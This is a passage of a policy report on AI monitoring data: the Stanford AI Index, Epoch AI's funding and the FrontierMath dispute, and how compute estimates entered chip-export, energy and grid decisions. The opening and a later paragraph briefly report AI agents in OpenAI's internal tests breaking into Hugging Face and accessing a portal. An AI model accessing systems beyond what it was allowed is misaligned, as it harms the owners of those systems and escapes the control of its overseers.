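California's rule wouldn't have covered the access either, since it involved no death, injury or catastrophic damage. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts once the developer knows about an incident, so it would have helped little if OpenAI learned of the access only when it searched its records. The planned Australian regulator is supposed to require rapid reporting, which will have the same limit unless developers must also monitor their agents during tests. A check of the portal's own logs was the best way to catch the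 access in June. That kind of monitoring let Hugging Face cut off its attackers within days.

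## Annual reports and data suppliers, and how far they depend on one another

Officials who want an overview of AI are more likely to read an annual report than the databases, polls and incident records behind it. The best-known annual report is the Stanford AI Index, and much of its data on models and chips comes from Epoch AI.

### How the Stanford AI Index is made

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the ninth edition, in April 2026. A small staff compiles it under an 18-member steering committee. Most members work at universities, but four have positions at companies that sell AI: Jack Clark at Anthropic, James Manyika at Google, Juan Carlos Niebles at Salesforce and Yoav Shoham at AI21 Labs.

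The staff produce some of the data themselves. To measure research on responsible AI, they searched the papers submitted to six conferences for keywords. People checked the papers with the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model sorted the rest using their titles and abstracts.

HAI thanks seven outside organisations for supplying much of the remaining data: Epoch AI, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, Quid, Zeki and McKinsey. It calls the result the most comprehensive, "independently sourced" picture of AI available. This overstates the data's independence, since GitHub and LinkedIn belong to Microsoft, which sells AI, and McKinsey advises companies on adopting it. The choice of supplier can also greatly affect the results. The 2026 edition puts adoption by organisations at 88%, probably from a McKinsey survey, while the Census Bureau found that 17% to 20% of American firms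 used AI.

Because the AI Index is published yearly, some of its figures go out of date before the next edition. The 2026 edition repeats Epoch AI's January figure of 3.3-fold yearly growth in the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI has since reported slower growth, but anyone quoting the latest AI Index will use the higher rate until spring 2027. The Index's first main finding also cites a jump in scores on SWE-bench Verified, two months after OpenAI published its audit of that benchmark's faults.

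### A ranking depends on its weights

HAI also ranks 36 countries with its Global AI Vibrancy Tool. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 42 indicators grouped into eight pillars, such as research, the economy and public opinion. A panel of experts chose a weight for each indicator and pillar, and the tool combines the weighted results into one score per country.

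An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Each country has a score from 0 to 100 on each of three pillars.

| | Research | Economy | Talent | Total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Total with weights of 40%, 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 30 | 63 | 57 |
| Country B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 57 | 59 |

Country A leads by 6 points under the first set of weights and trails by 2 under the second, although nothing in either country has changed. A is 40 points ahead on research and 40 behind on talent, so moving a tenth of the total weight from research to talent shifts the gap by 8 points.

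The real ranking is much more secure at the top. In the 2025 edition, the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to Aigazine. If the pillar scores differed as much as in the example, putting China first would require moving about half of all the weight. But AI Spectrum India reports that small differences separate much of the top 20, so a country's rise from 14th to 11th may result from the panel's choices.

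Some weights also reflect how much data exists. HAI measures a country's record on responsible AI by its conference papers on the subject, and Fattorini and colleagues gave that pillar a lower weight because the data are limited. A country whose companies test their products carefully but publish little would get no credit for the testing.

Changes in the indicators make the rankings hard to compare over time. The United Kingdom came third in the 2024 edition and India in the 2025 edition, but Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025) note in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* that HAI streamlined its indicators between the two. AI Spectrum India says the number fell from 42 to 23, although Outlook Business's *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* still described the tool as having 42. AI Spectrum India adds that a new talent pillar, which replaced separate measures of education,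 workforce and diversity, suits India's strengths. India may have overtaken the United Kingdom, or it may only have gained from the new formula.

HAI lets users set their own weights, an advantage over most rival rankings, but news reports usually give only the default order. An earlier version of the tool seems to have avoided this problem by having no default ranking. Roger Swannell's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, a personal note that appears to copy the tool's old description, calls single rankings of countries "notoriously tricky" and says it was more responsible to let readers choose.

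### Reviews without a ranking

The OECD.AI Policy Observatory's main product is a catalogue of national AI strategies and policies, which a ministry drafting its own rules can search to see what others have tried. The Observatory doesn't rank countries. By Fattorini and colleagues' count, it covers 60 countries and 118 indicators, and anyone can download the data.

A catalogue of this kind records what governments have announced. The AI Index uses similar data on national strategies from the consultancy Oxford Insights, and Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) warns that these data show what governments intend, not how well they have carried it out. The same caution applies to the OECD's catalogue.

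The OECD and Stanford are also connected in some ways. Clark's entry in the AI Index committee list includes the OECD as well as Anthropic. LinkedIn thanks collaborators at both OECD.AI and Stanford's HAI for feedback on its measures of AI skills and hiring, so if the OECD and Stanford publish similar figures on talent, both may come from LinkedIn.

The International AI Safety Report is closer to a scientific review. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The report assesses published research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and doesn't recommend policies. Unlike a ranking, it can describe disagreements between studies, but when only one group has measured something, there are no other results to compare.

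### Who pays Epoch AI

For training compute, chip ownership and large clusters, that one group is often Epoch AI. Volunteers founded it after their 2022 paper on trends in training compute attracted attention. In early 2025 it left the organisation that had handled its finances and became an independent nonprofit with its own board. It had 21 full-time staff at the end of 2025, and that year it spent $5 million and raised $10.3 million, according to Epoch AI (2026).

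Almost all of Epoch AI's donations come from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also makes grants on AI governance. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and those with a stated amount add up to about $50 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of this, or about 96%. Its latest grant, of $22.7 million in October 2026, is more than four times what Epoch AI spent in all of 2025.

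This dependence doesn't show that Coefficient Giving influences the figures. Epoch AI says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners and doesn't lobby or recommend policies. But Coefficient Giving would notice if the data changed. One of its managing directors says its AI grantmaking depends on how soon advanced AI will arrive, and that it often uses numbers from Epoch AI's reports to judge this.

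Epoch AI also does paid work for many of the organisations that use or appear in its data:

| Type of client | Examples of paid work |
|---|---|
| Governments | Consultations for the UK AI Security Institute, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the EU AI Office |
| AI companies | The FrontierMath benchmark for OpenAI, research reports and model evaluations for Google DeepMind, an evaluation for xAI, a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic |
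| Other monitoring bodies | A joint report on the cost of AI development with the AI Index, a software benchmark for METR |
| Investors | Consultations for Bridgewater and research for Sequoia Capital |

Epoch AI advises the EU AI Office and also works for companies whose models the office oversees. Its estimates are the main public evidence of which closed models exceed the EU's compute threshold.

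The capabilities index similarly grew out of a study, "Rosetta Stone", that Google DeepMind commissioned, and it now ranks Google's models against their competitors'. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest scores, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but readers should know about Google's role.

Outsiders can't tell how much of Epoch AI's income comes from AI companies, because it names its clients without giving the amounts they pay. Subtracting the listed donations for 2025, almost $10 million, from its total income would leave only about $0.3 million for everything else. That seems too little for 13 commissions, one of which was a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, so Epoch AI probably counts donations and total income differently. It also invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, whose prices its reports could in principle affect.

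### The dispute over FrontierMath

The most serious doubts about Epoch AI's independence arose from FrontierMath, a benchmark it announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems under confidentiality agreements. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%, while Epoch AI put models such as GPT-4 and Gemini below 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported. A new version of the benchmark's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support only after this announcement.

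In January 2025, a post on LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except those to a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems with anyone else or to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor.

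The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI told only those who asked. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for openness.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train models on the problems. Commenters replied that a developer can benefit without training on them. It can test many experimental versions of a model on the problems and continue with whichever scores best, which gradually fits the model to the test. One of the mathematicians doubted that anyone could check even a written promise. Besiroglu answered that AI companies gain a lot from a test their models haven't seen. That is true for their private research, but companies also gain from a high score when they launch a product.

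Epoch AI can use the holdout set to look for this. If a model did much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the other 50, that would suggest the developer had used them. But the check can only detect a large effect, because the two scores of a model that solves about half the problems could differ by 15 percentage points by chance.

OpenAI later commissioned 50 harder problems, FrontierMath Tier 4, of which 20 were held out. That is a larger share than before, but with so few problems, chance could produce a gap of nearly 30 points between scores on the two sets. The question matters less for the newest models, since GPT-6 Astra solved about 98% of the corrected Tier 4 problems and so missed only about one.

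In *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), Epoch AI conceded that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in its models' results on the benchmark. Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them and name the sponsors from the start. It now publishes a list of its funders and clients, which shows that OpenAI also paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026. This audit probably led to the June corrections. If so, the company with the most interest in the scores also paid to correct the test. Leaving the benchmark flawed would have helped nobody, and the arrangement is at least public this time.

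### Three citations, one source

Circular sourcing happens when several documents seem to confirm a claim but all took it, directly or indirectly, from the same source. This can easily happen by accident with Epoch AI's data, because they are free, well organised and better than most alternatives.

Its database of large GPU clusters is an example. The AI Index's policy chapter uses it to measure "compute sovereignty", the computing capacity a state controls. The chapter counts 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. The Federal Reserve staff note comparing countries' AI computing uses the same database. So does a KIRA Center report on Germany's compute strategy. Its author says that it informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

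An official in Berlin could therefore cite a university, a central bank and a think tank while relying on only one piece of evidence. If Epoch AI's researchers missed a group of clusters, all three documents would omit them too. This is a realistic concern because the database lacks most of the world's cluster capacity. HAI says in a footnote that the count is a proxy, but later summaries may leave that out.

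The value of several sources can be calculated if their errors are about the same size. The number of independent estimates that n estimates are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Three estimates with unrelated errors count as three. If r is 0.5, perhaps because they use some of the same data, they count as one and a half, and if all three copied the same figure, they count as one. If each source has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, three independent sources would all be badly wrong 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% for three copies of the same source.

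Stanford HAI takes its count of notable models by country from Epoch AI, and the count also contributes to HAI's ranking of countries. Epoch's staff choose models that advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are highly cited. In 2025 the United States had 59, China 35 and South Korea 8. A model counts for every country where one of its authors works, so the countries in HAI's chart add up to 107, although its count by sector has only 102 models. When HAI announced its 2024 ranking, it gave notable models as one reason for the American lead, which it called "significant". Someone who cites both the ranking and the model count as evidence of American strength is counting some of the same evidence twice.

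Training compute estimates carry a subtler risk, because Epoch AI infers some of them from benchmark scores. A researcher could use those estimates to show that models with more compute score higher, when the estimation method had partly produced that result. Epoch AI's confidence labels help to prevent this mistake, but a chart in someone else's report may omit them.

### One shared database or rival estimates

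The main reasons to rely on one supplier are practical. Definitions stay the same from year to year, and a correction in one place can reach everyone who uses the data. Without a single supplier, results can conflict, as when four counts of Hugging Face downloads gave four different leaders because each included different models. HAI could curate its own list of notable models, but it would be paying to repeat work, and readers would have to reconcile two slightly different lists.

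A report that relies on a single supplier is also affected by that supplier's priorities. Epoch AI planned to concentrate on the frontier in 2026 and pay less attention to other models. If it has done so, the next AI Index could show fewer notable models from smaller countries even if those countries released as many as before. A supplier can also lose staff, as Epoch AI did in 2025 when Besiroglu and three others left to found Mechanize, a start-up that produces data for automating work.

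Rival estimates are most useful where the answer depends on judgement. For example, ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute showed how much Epoch AI's ownership figure leaves out. The detection rate for chip smuggling is largely a guess, so a second team that chose its own rate and collected its own data would add more than another report quoting the first team's estimate.

A second full database would add little for data that anyone can look up, such as a model's release date or published parameter count. It would be cheaper for another group to draw a random sample of entries and redo them from the original documents without seeing Epoch AI's answers. If ten of 200 sampled entries had serious errors, the error rate would be about 5%, with a 90% interval of roughly 3% to 8%. For the least certain estimates of closed models, comparing the two teams' answers would also show how much the estimates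 depend on who makes them.

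## Government decisions in which such data was used

Officials and legislators often quote estimates of AI computing power, but this doesn't show that the estimates affected government decisions. Here, a figure is "cited" if it appears in a document or statement connected with a decision, "shaping" if officials used it to work out which options to consider or how large to make them, and "decisive" if they would have decided differently without it.

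A decision's published text is enough to prove that officials cited a figure. Proving that the figure shaped their options requires a document from before the decision, such as an options paper or a draft rule, showing that officials used the figure to set the size of an option or rule one out. Proof that a figure was decisive is rare, because nobody can observe what officials would have decided without it. The best evidence would be a commitment in advance, for example to approve chip sales only if China's own production passes a stated level. A memo recording that an official changed position after seeing a new estimate would also help. An estimate made after a decision can't have influenced it.

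| Decision or advice | Figure and its origin | Paper trail | Grade the evidence reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not to restrict open-weight models, July 2024 | No adequate measure of the added risk | Published report | Shaping, possibly decisive |
| National caps on chip exports, January 2025 | About 50,000 H100s per country, set by US officials | Published rule | Shaping |
| H20 sales to China, July 2025 | 200,000 Huawei chips a year, from the Commerce Department | Testimony to Congress | Cited, but not as a reason |
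| H200 sales to China, December 2025 | "A few million" Huawei chips in 2026, from White House officials | One unnamed source | Shaping, if the source is right |
| Push for tighter chip controls, November 2026 | Nearly 880,000 approved chips, from licence records | Records released by a House committee | Cited |
| Federal Reserve and International Energy Agency analysis | Epoch AI's data | Published citations | Cited |
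| German compute strategy | Under 2% of world capacity, from Epoch AI's data | Submission to a ministry | Cited |
| Texas pause on data centre approvals, August 2026 | 474 gigawatts of requests to the grid | The queue itself | Shaping |

Of these eight cases, four get the lowest grade and four the middle grade, though one of the middle four belongs there only if a single unnamed source is right. The data was not clearly decisive in any of them. Governments keep most options papers secret, so the data may have had more influence than outsiders can show.

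### Caps on countries, then sales to China

BIS published the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, China and other embargoed countries could not, and most other countries had a national cap through 2027. BIS expressed the cap in "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the cap of 790 million allowed about 50,000 H100s.

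Officials needed a unit for adding up different chips to write such a cap, so measurement shaped the rule, but the number was a policy choice. The cap was half the size of Colossus 1, the largest data centre when the rule was being drafted, which suggests that officials wanted to keep the largest training runs in the United States and allied countries. The Trump administration scrapped the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply. It objected to the burden on companies and the damage to relations with the capped countries, and neither objection depends on whether 50,000 was the right number.

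The US government restricted exports of the H20 to China in April 2025. Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that on 12 June Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make just 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. The hearing was about BIS's budget and its enforcement of export controls, according to the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2025). The figure supported his case that the controls were working, but he also warned against a false sense of security because China was catching up quickly.

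About a month later, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Lutnick defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A low estimate of Huawei's output could support withholding American chips, since China may badly need them, or selling a weaker chip now to keep Huawei from winning customers while it is still small. The official figure was probably also too low as a count of all Huawei's chips, since Epoch AI and IDC later estimated the 2025 total at about 800,000.

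### "A few million" Huawei chips

The December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales is the best documented case in which a number may have influenced the outcome. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deliberations, who said President Trump concluded that the sales carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems. Officials had considered options ranging from no AI chip exports to unlimited exports that would overwhelm Huawei. If that account is right, a view of Huawei's strength influenced the choice.

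The view rested on claims that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a system built from 72 Blackwell chips, and that Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Bloomberg is the only source for this account, and *Axios*, Tom's Hardware and a congressional letter repeat parts of its reporting.

The first claim is roughly correct. A 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to DeepSeek research cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At that rate, the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix equal about 230 H100s, while the 72 Blackwells equal about 180. But Huawei needs more than five times as many chips, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much computing China can build in total.

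The total depends on the second claim, which looks much too high. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* compares it with reports at the time that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000 of the chips in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated 430,000, or about 1.5 million counting all of Huawei's Ascend chips.

How much the American sales would add depends on which estimate of Huawei's output is right. If "a few million" means three million, Huawei's 910C output would equal about 1.8 million H100s. The roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026, at about one H100-equivalent each, would increase that total by about half. With 600,000 Huawei chips, worth about 360,000 H100s, the same approvals would more than triple the total. An official could reasonably have seen the sales as a modest addition only if they believed the high figure.

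Officials may have confused a stockpile, which Huawei could use only once, with yearly production. According to The Wire China, Nvidia's 2025 report to the government cited a news report that Huawei had obtained two to three million AI chips made by TSMC through illegal diversion. Lennart Heim, a researcher on chip policy, told the magazine that this undermines Nvidia's argument, because Huawei would not have gone to TSMC if it could make so many chips itself. It is not known whether the White House figure came from this stockpile, but the numbers are similar.

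John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, made a related objection in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December. He pointed out that the critical components of the 910C came from Taiwan and South Korea, and that it was far from clear China could make the chip at scale alone. He also cited Epoch AI for the claim that the United States had roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power. That figure came from the database of large GPU clusters, and the letter did not mention that the database covers only a small share of the total. Epoch AI's later estimate from customs data is similar, at 72%.

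Moolenaar asked for a briefing on "the evidence and analysis underlying the H200 decision" by 15 January 2026, the day the new rule took effect. At a House hearing on 14 January, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, urged the administration to reverse the decision (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026), but the administration kept it.

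The official documents don't mention Huawei's output. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, Kessler said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule's explanatory text estimates the extra paperwork, at 28.3 hours for 100 more licence applications a year, but not China's computing power. This doesn't prove that officials had no such estimate, because American law requires agencies to estimate paperwork but exempts export control rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and answer comments on it.

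The technical limits in the rule seem to come from product specifications. BIS allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has a total processing performance of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second by AMD's published figures. The limits are just above the specifications of a chip that officials had already decided to allow, so officials probably didn't base them on an estimate of how much computing power China could safely have.

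In March 2026, US officials discussed capping sales of Nvidia's H200 at 75,000 chips per Chinese buyer, a limit that would have been easier to connect with such an estimate. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that the cap would also count comparable AMD chips. A company running 75,000 H200s at a third of their peak speed could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under seven weeks. The licence records show approvals of 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent's approval was twice the proposed cap, so officials either dropped the idea or applied it in some other way.

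The Huawei estimate was probably not decisive. The administration loosened controls in July 2025, when its own officials had put Huawei's output at 200,000 chips a year, and again in December, when they reportedly expected a few million. Policy moved in the same direction both times even though the estimate had grown more than tenfold. Nvidia's lobbying and the wish to sell American technology were present both times.

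### Evidence that waited for a scandal

The clearest example of good data that didn't influence government decisions is the work on smuggled and rented chips. CNAS published its estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips on 11 June 2025, the day before Kessler's testimony. It also calculated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024. Even the low end was evidence of smuggling, but according to Grunewald, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent years denying that there was any.

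CNAS recommended that Congress grant the White House's request to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million. The request predates the estimate, so the estimate can't have prompted it. At a July 2026 hearing, Kessler was still seeking a budget increase, this time of $215 million, and called his enforcement unit overburdened, according to the website Legis1.

Commerce Department agents had also investigated Megaspeed for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, but Commerce did not restrict exports to the company until 23 November 2026. By then, The New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials regarded a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang admitted the relationship, resigned and returned to his post within two weeks. Lau and colleagues credit the scandal with reviving a bipartisan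 push to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would bar China for good from buying the most advanced chips or renting them remotely.

Data played some part in the push. The Commerce Department already knew what was in the licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chair released on 19 November, but the release gave Congress and the public a figure to debate. The department's interim rule on renting chips abroad had come out three days before, so public reaction to the records can't have prompted it. Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute appeared five days before the rule, too late to have shaped it, though ChinaTalk and Epoch AI had published similar work months earlier.

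On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that it now uses software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Data from this software could be far better than any outside estimate, but Nvidia would hold that data.

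Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the hearing that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. His testimony, or the internal memos that Congress could demand after it, might show which estimates of Huawei's output officials had when they chose to allow sales of the H200.

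### Advice to wait for evidence

The July 2024 report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, comes closest to stating what evidence would have changed its conclusion. President Biden's executive order on AI had asked the department whether the government should restrict the release of powerful models' weights. The report assessed the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and existing tools such as web search. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

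The report therefore advised against restrictions for the time being and recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with indicators of risk and act if it showed a serious problem. The agency gave this advice partly because measurements were lacking, and its reasoning implies that strong evidence of danger could have reversed the advice. This condition is more explicit than any in the chip decisions.

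Still, the missing data may not have been decisive. The government's policy was already to leave open-weight models alone, and many researchers and companies wanted to keep it, so better evidence might have changed the arguments but not the outcome. The report was also only advisory, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that commissioned it. CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models now provide some of the evidence the report asked for. For that evidence to lead to a decision as the report intended, someone would have to specify in advance which test results would justify a restriction.

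### Central banks and energy forecasts

Central banks and energy agencies use AI data mainly to explain changes in trade, investment and electricity demand. Epoch AI lists a Federal Reserve staff note and the International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI*, both from 2025, among notable uses of its work. Both uses are citations, and one way to judge their importance is to check whether each document's conclusion would hold without them.

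The findings of *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a second Federal Reserve staff note, would mostly hold even if Epoch AI's data on clusters were wrong. The note uses that data for its charts of computing capacity, which show that the United States has about 17 times as much as the European Union. Its account of trade relies on customs statistics, which show that imports of AI-related goods had grown to 2.7 times their early 2018 level by the second quarter of 2025, while imports of all goods had grown to only 1.4 times theirs.

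Staff notes don't set interest rates, so to show that AI data shaped a rate decision, a researcher would need the analysis that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the officials who vote on rates. The Federal Reserve publishes those documents after about five years, so evidence about 2025 decisions should appear from around 2031.

Errors could matter more in energy, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. Its scenarios for 2035 range from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours. A government that planned for the wrong scenario could build far more than it needs or run short. The agency's projection would shape a decision if an energy ministry used it to set how much capacity to plan for, and the ministry's planning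 documents would show that.

EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, paid Epoch AI for a report on the power that AI training will need. Epoch AI also briefed members of Congress, congressional staff and British AI officials in 2025, and took part in the first meeting of a British government council on AI and energy. Briefings can influence the options officials consider without leaving a trace in published documents, so citation counts probably understate Epoch AI's influence.

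### Germany's share of the world's chips

In September 2025, Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025), in *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, a report for the KIRA Center, used Epoch AI's cluster data to calculate that Germany has less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity. One of them, Monika Schnitzer, chairs the council of economists that advises the German government. They proposed three strategies for the end of 2028:

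| Strategy | H100-equivalents needed | Power for the computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in some areas | 850,000 | 0.8 gigawatts |
| Use AI in all areas | 3.4 million | 3.4 gigawatts |
| Use AI in all areas and train German frontier models | 6 million | 5.9 gigawatts |

The report uses Epoch AI's figure to describe the problem, but the size of each strategy depends on assumptions about how much AI Germany will use. The German systems for which the report gives a figure, including planned ones, total about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Even the smallest strategy would need nearly five times as many, so an error of a factor of two in Germany's share wouldn't close the gap.

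The claim that Germany will fall further behind is weaker, because it relies on other countries' announcements. The comparison includes a planned campus in Abu Dhabi with 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Fox and colleagues say the figures for planned clusters are uncertain and partly based on unofficial reports. Even a tenth of the Abu Dhabi campus would be far larger than anything planned in Germany, but many of the smaller differences between countries could disappear if other projects are also scaled back.

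The report was submitted to the digital ministry's consultation on a data centre strategy, and KIRA also filed a version in the German parliament's lobby register. Its figure was therefore cited to the government. The figure would count as having shaped the strategy if the government adopted one of the report's three targets, or if a draft from before the consultation had a smaller target.

### The queue for the Texas grid

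Texas paused approvals of data centres in August 2026, when requests to connect to its grid had reached about 474 gigawatts. Demand on the whole grid peaked at about 85.5 gigawatts in August 2023, a record at the time.

The queue for grid connections is a poor forecast of demand. Applying for a connection costs far less than building a data centre, so a developer who wants one site can apply for several and keep whichever gets power first. If a company plans a single one-gigawatt campus and applies in three places, the queue grows by three gigawatts. Developers also have a reason to apply early for projects they may never finance, because waiting would put them further back in the queue.

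Chip production also suggests that most of the requests won't become data centres. Epoch AI's data imply that the AI chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 needed data centres with about 4.2 gigawatts of power, or 17 gigawatts a year. At that rate, it would take 28 years for new chips to need 474 gigawatts, even if every chip sold worldwide went to Texas. If the yearly figure doubled every year, it would still take almost five years. Some of the requests may come from other industries, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

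The doubtful number may still have led to a sensible decision. Even if only a tenth of the requests are real, they would add up to 47 gigawatts, more than half of the 2023 record, which is a good reason to stop and sort the serious projects from the rest. The number of requests is also the right measure of the reviewers' workload. Using the same figure to plan new power stations would be dangerous, since customers could end up paying for capacity that nobody uses.

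The queue counts as having shaped the decision because a pause only makes sense if there are more requests than the grid can handle. To show that the queue was decisive, regulators would need to have recorded how long a queue they would have tolerated without a pause. If they now require deposits or proof of financing, the number of remaining applications will be a much better estimate of what developers intend to build.

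## Proposals for a permanent government monitoring capacity

The US government decided on chip sales to China without publishing any estimate of China's computing power. Proposals for permanent government teams that would produce such estimates date back to at least 2021. The early proposals relied on public information and voluntary cooperation from companies, while most of those from 2026 would require AI companies to open their records.

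### The 2021 proposal and what came of it

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track the effects of AI systems already in use and the research that could lead to new ones. Their main example was face recognition. In 2018 the academic study Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The next year NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark proposed running such tests continuously, because companies keep changing their products after an audit.

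Under Whittlestone and Clark's plan, government staff would choose what to measure and maintain the datasets and search tools, while universities or companies could do part of the work. Officials would use the results to check whether products comply with the law, direct research funding, compare countries and spot risks early. Whittlestone and Clark feared that a government would set up a measurement team with no connection to actual decisions, so they recommended starting with small pilot projects, each for officials with a specific problem to solve.

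Much of what they listed now has a regular measure, but governments produce only some of them:

| Proposed in 2021 | What exists in 2026 | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI systems | Tests of capabilities and safeguards | UK AISI, CAISI |
| National record of harm from AI | AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD, from news reports |
| Adoption by industry | Business surveys | Census Bureau, Eurostat |
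| Who controls computing power | Databases of chips and data centres | Epoch AI |
| Comparison of countries | Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford HAI |

The most important gap for export decisions is in the fourth row, where officials depend on a nonprofit. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without public investment, companies would pay for measurement that suited their own interests. This has only partly happened, since Epoch AI has both donors and corporate clients.

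In hindsight, the weakest part of the 2021 proposal is its limit on access. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to company information, so governments would have tested only systems that any customer could buy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests, where no customer could have seen them.

Whittlestone had moved on from this position by June 2023, when she and Nikhil Mulani wrote an article for GovAI proposing a pilot scheme in which developers of large models would voluntarily share information about them with the UK government. A month later the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a review of how governments could monitor the field. AISI now provides part of what the pilot would have provided, because it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, but no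 British law obliges a developer to take part.

### Reports that the law requires

The United States proposed compulsory reporting in 2024 but did not adopt it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a draft rule for the leading developers and cloud providers. According to Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirement for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024), they would have had to report on their development work, their cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do dangerous things. The rule would have covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

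With such reports, BIS would have known about the largest American training runs without relying on outside estimates. The rule would have revealed little about China, except where Chinese companies used American cloud providers.

The rule's legal basis was weak. It rested on President Biden's executive order, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warned that the next administration might overturn the order's reporting duties or that courts might strike down this use of the act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An update to *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirements for AI Developers* (Werner, 2024) described the rule as still not final in August 2025.

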